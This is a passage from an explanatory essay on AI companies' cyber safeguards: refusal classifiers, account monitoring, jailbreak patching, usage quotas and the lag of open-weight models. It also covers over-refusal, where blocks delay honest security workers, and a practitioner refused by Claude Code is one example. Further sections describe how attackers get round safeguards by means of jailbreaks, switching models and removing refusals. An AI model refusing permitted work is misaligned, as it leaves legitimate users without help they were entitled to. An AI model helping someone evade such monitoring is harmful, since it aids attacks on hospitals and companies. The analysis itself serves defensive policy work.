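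Anthropic has responded by blocking two kinds of request on its more capable models. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* labels the first kind "prohibited" uses, which have little or no legitimate purpose, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The second kind, "high risk dual use", includes tasks that honest security workers also need to do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. These workers can apply to the verification programme to have the second block removed.

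A block on ransomware code mainly affects people who want to become suppliers, like the criminal with basic coding skills whom Anthropic caught selling it. An established affiliate loses little because he can rent ransomware. A block on stealing data in bulk interferes with his own work, but neither block covers the ordinary help he wants, such as translating messages.

Even when a block works, it usually only slows a skilled person down. Suppose an operator needs 100 hours for an intrusion by hand and 10 hours with AI. If refusals add five hours, she is still 6.7 times as fast as she was without AI. Refusals would have to add 90 hours to remove the whole gain. Suppose instead that a novice gets six refusals and has a 30% chance of giving up after each one. Only about 12% of such novices would continue after the sixth. Half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial had a request refused,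 so refusals are common, but the trial can't show how many people would abandon a real attack because of them.

A refusal sometimes hinders skilled attackers as much as novices. For example, a crew that asks a model to find an unknown flaw in a well-protected system may be unable to find one by hand.

Blocking also hinders honest users. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton), a security practitioner recounts how Claude Code refused his request and Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he registered. For a company in the middle of a break-in, a delay of a few days could be expensive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's checks may interrupt work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. OpenAI expects the checks to create more friction at first than it ultimately wants.

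### Monitoring what users do over time

In the third layer, a cheap model scans users' conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one. Because no user is waiting, this layer can examine conversations more closely than a real-time classifier can. The delay matters little in biology, where a novice will probably need weeks or months of laboratory work and may come back with questions throughout. In cyber, the FBI has seen attackers go from first targeting a network to gaining privileged access (control over important parts of it) in under three hours. Monitoring that takes a day would be too late to stop such a break-in, though it might still catch the attackers while they were sorting the stolen files.

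Monitoring may still work better against a skilled crew than against a novice, because a crew that wants to attack many companies has to use the model a lot. If monitoring has a 10% chance of noticing each intrusion, and the chances are independent, a crew that attempts 20 has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 10% for a novice who attempts one.

Closing an account also hinders a skilled crew more than a novice. A novice who already has her answer can continue without the model, but a crew that uses the model for labour needs it again for each new victim, so it loses that help immediately. The distinction isn't perfect, since a novice in a laboratory may need months of troubleshooting help, and a crew keeps any exploits and scripts that the model wrote.

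Guru and colleagues found that the riskiest attackers often use an ordinary range of techniques, which partly undermines this argument. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect other signs, such as agents that carry out many steps without a person. But a crew that used the same 16 techniques on 50 companies would still have a very unusual list of targets, so monitoring that tracked targets could still find it.

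A developer would need to look across conversations to do this. OpenAI writes that it has improved Astra's safeguards in this respect, expanded the context its monitoring covers for high-risk users, and made Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

Usage limits would reduce a crew's capacity most directly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists lower quotas among the measures the company could take if risk increases, along with making users verify themselves again and removing their access. A lower quota reduces the number of attempts in the formula for an operator's weekly successes, but it would do almost nothing to stop a novice who wanted to attack one hospital.

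Honest security firms use models heavily, for example to check thousands of customers' programs. Developers would have to exempt them from safeguards against heavy use, probably through the same vetting that controls access. Attackers can also spread their work across several models and accounts, so OpenAI wants AI companies to share signs of abuse faster.

### Responding to jailbreaks

Anthropic planned to find new jailbreaks through monitoring and rewards for people who report them, and then to retrain its classifiers to catch them. If it couldn't retrain them immediately, it would adjust the model's instructions. OpenAI has a similar response team for Astra that works around the clock.

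Blocking published jailbreaks works best against people who copy them, as many novices presumably do. Once the developer blocks one, these people have to wait for someone to publish another. A skilled attacker may be able to find her own, and has good reason to keep it secret.

A novice making a virus would need help for months, so a developer that fixed a jailbreak within a week would interrupt her near the beginning. But if each intrusion took a skilled operator ten hours, he could finish four in the same week. To prevent most of the harm from a crew that already had victims lined up, the developer would have to fix the jailbreak within hours, although a fix that took a week would still stop the following week's attacks.

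### How well the cyber measures work

Public evidence that these safeguards reduce cyberattacks is scarce, and the clearest figures come from the developers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get an answer from Astra, up from about 2.4. Repeated attempts would also give monitoring systems more chances to detect the attacker. But OpenAI chose the requests, and the refusal rate doesn't show whether attackers who are refused would give up, do the work themselves or use another company's model.

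Government testers have mostly measured what models can do with the safeguards off. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate route in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

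The result shows how much the restrictions hold back, if they work. It may also overstate how dangerous the models are, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Some evidence comes from which models attackers choose. ARTEX, an open-source program released in the summer of 2026, connects a language model to hacking tools and runs intrusions with several agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* covers a November FBI alert about it. Attackers can connect ARTEX to Claude or OpenAI's models, but the FBI found that most of the instances it analysed used Chinese ones, chiefly DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributed this to the Chinese models' abilities, low cost and lack of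 visible safeguards against requests framed as penetration testing.

This suggests that safeguards do drive some attackers away from the strictest AI companies, although those who switched kept attacking. Price could also explain much of the switching. In AISI's tests earlier in the year, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro. A group that wanted to attack hundreds of companies might choose the cheaper model even if no model ever refused a request.

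Small groups use ARTEX to run several campaigns at once, which is capacity uplift. The FBI says it also lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. According to The Vanguard USA, the security company CrowdStrike has reported that a Chinese group used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 is known to have breached far fewer, though the two groups may have chosen very different targets.

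ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for the attacks and removed the tool from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in October. The FBI warned that copies and modified versions continue to spread (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*).

### The limit set by open-weight models

The four layers work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't check requests, ban users or fix a jailbreak. Trained refusals come with the download, but users can often remove them easily.

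AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones in July 2026. Each model attempted 70 short cyber tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

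AISI used fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence. It also warns that the results don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Another test that July suggested that open-weight models still trailed the best models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave models 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated corporate network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on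 cyber* (Barry), a later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. Restricting Astra would then have delayed access to its abilities by about half a year at most. Defenders could do something useful in that time, though it is a short delay for a developer to rely on.

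The lag between frontier and open-weight models protects less against a crew that is short of labour than against one that lacks expertise. Much of the work a crew wants to hand over is routine, and models from a year ago can already do some of it. OpenAI acknowledges in its April 2026 plan that criminals don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. Some attackers' preference for DeepSeek's cheap Flash models seems to support this. But a crew that needs to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems does have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

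Novices also gain something from the lag, since they can use the same downloaded models. Setting one up takes some technical skill, which a group with its own system administrators would have and a beginner might not. But software like ARTEX reduces the skill required, and an attacker who can buy access to an open-weight model from a company doesn't have to run it herself.

### Giving defenders a head start

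A delay of a few months is more useful in cyber than in biology because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser can report it to the developer, which can send a fix to every user. The model that would have helped an attacker find the flaw also helps the defender find it, and each fix stops both novices and experts from exploiting it.

OpenAI used its specialised cyber model to examine Chrome's JavaScript engine and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI also says it found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain wider permissions. In August 2026 it was still working with others to fix them.

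Biology has no equally quick fix. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to first authorisation, and then people had to be vaccinated one by one. A laboratory with early access to a powerful model might design a vaccine sooner, but testing and manufacturing it could easily take longer than the four to seven months before an open-weight model caught up. Restricting access in biology therefore mostly keeps a capability away from attackers for as long as possible.

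Defenders in cyber can still waste their head start if they find flaws faster than they can fix them. Finding flaws may not be the slowest part of the work, and by Phetmanee's reasoning, speeding up any part except the slowest adds nothing. If an operating system's maintainers could fix five flaws a week, fixing 400 would take 80 weeks, by which time the head start would be long over. They can prioritise the worst flaws, and AI can help write the fixes, but somebody has to check that a fix doesn't break anything.

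Fixes also work only once they are installed, and many companies are slow to install updates. An announced flaw is easier to attack than an unknown one because an attacker no longer has to find it. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, although OpenAI suspected it might have seen some of the answers in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

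Early access also goes mostly to organisations that already have good security staff. OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run these models themselves, and plans to reach them through security companies and government programmes. Ransomware crews can choose such organisations because they are poorly protected. Some of these organisations will benefit without doing anything, for instance when their browsers update themselves. But a crew could still get into a hospital through an old server that nobody updates, using a flaw that the server's maker fixed a year earlier.
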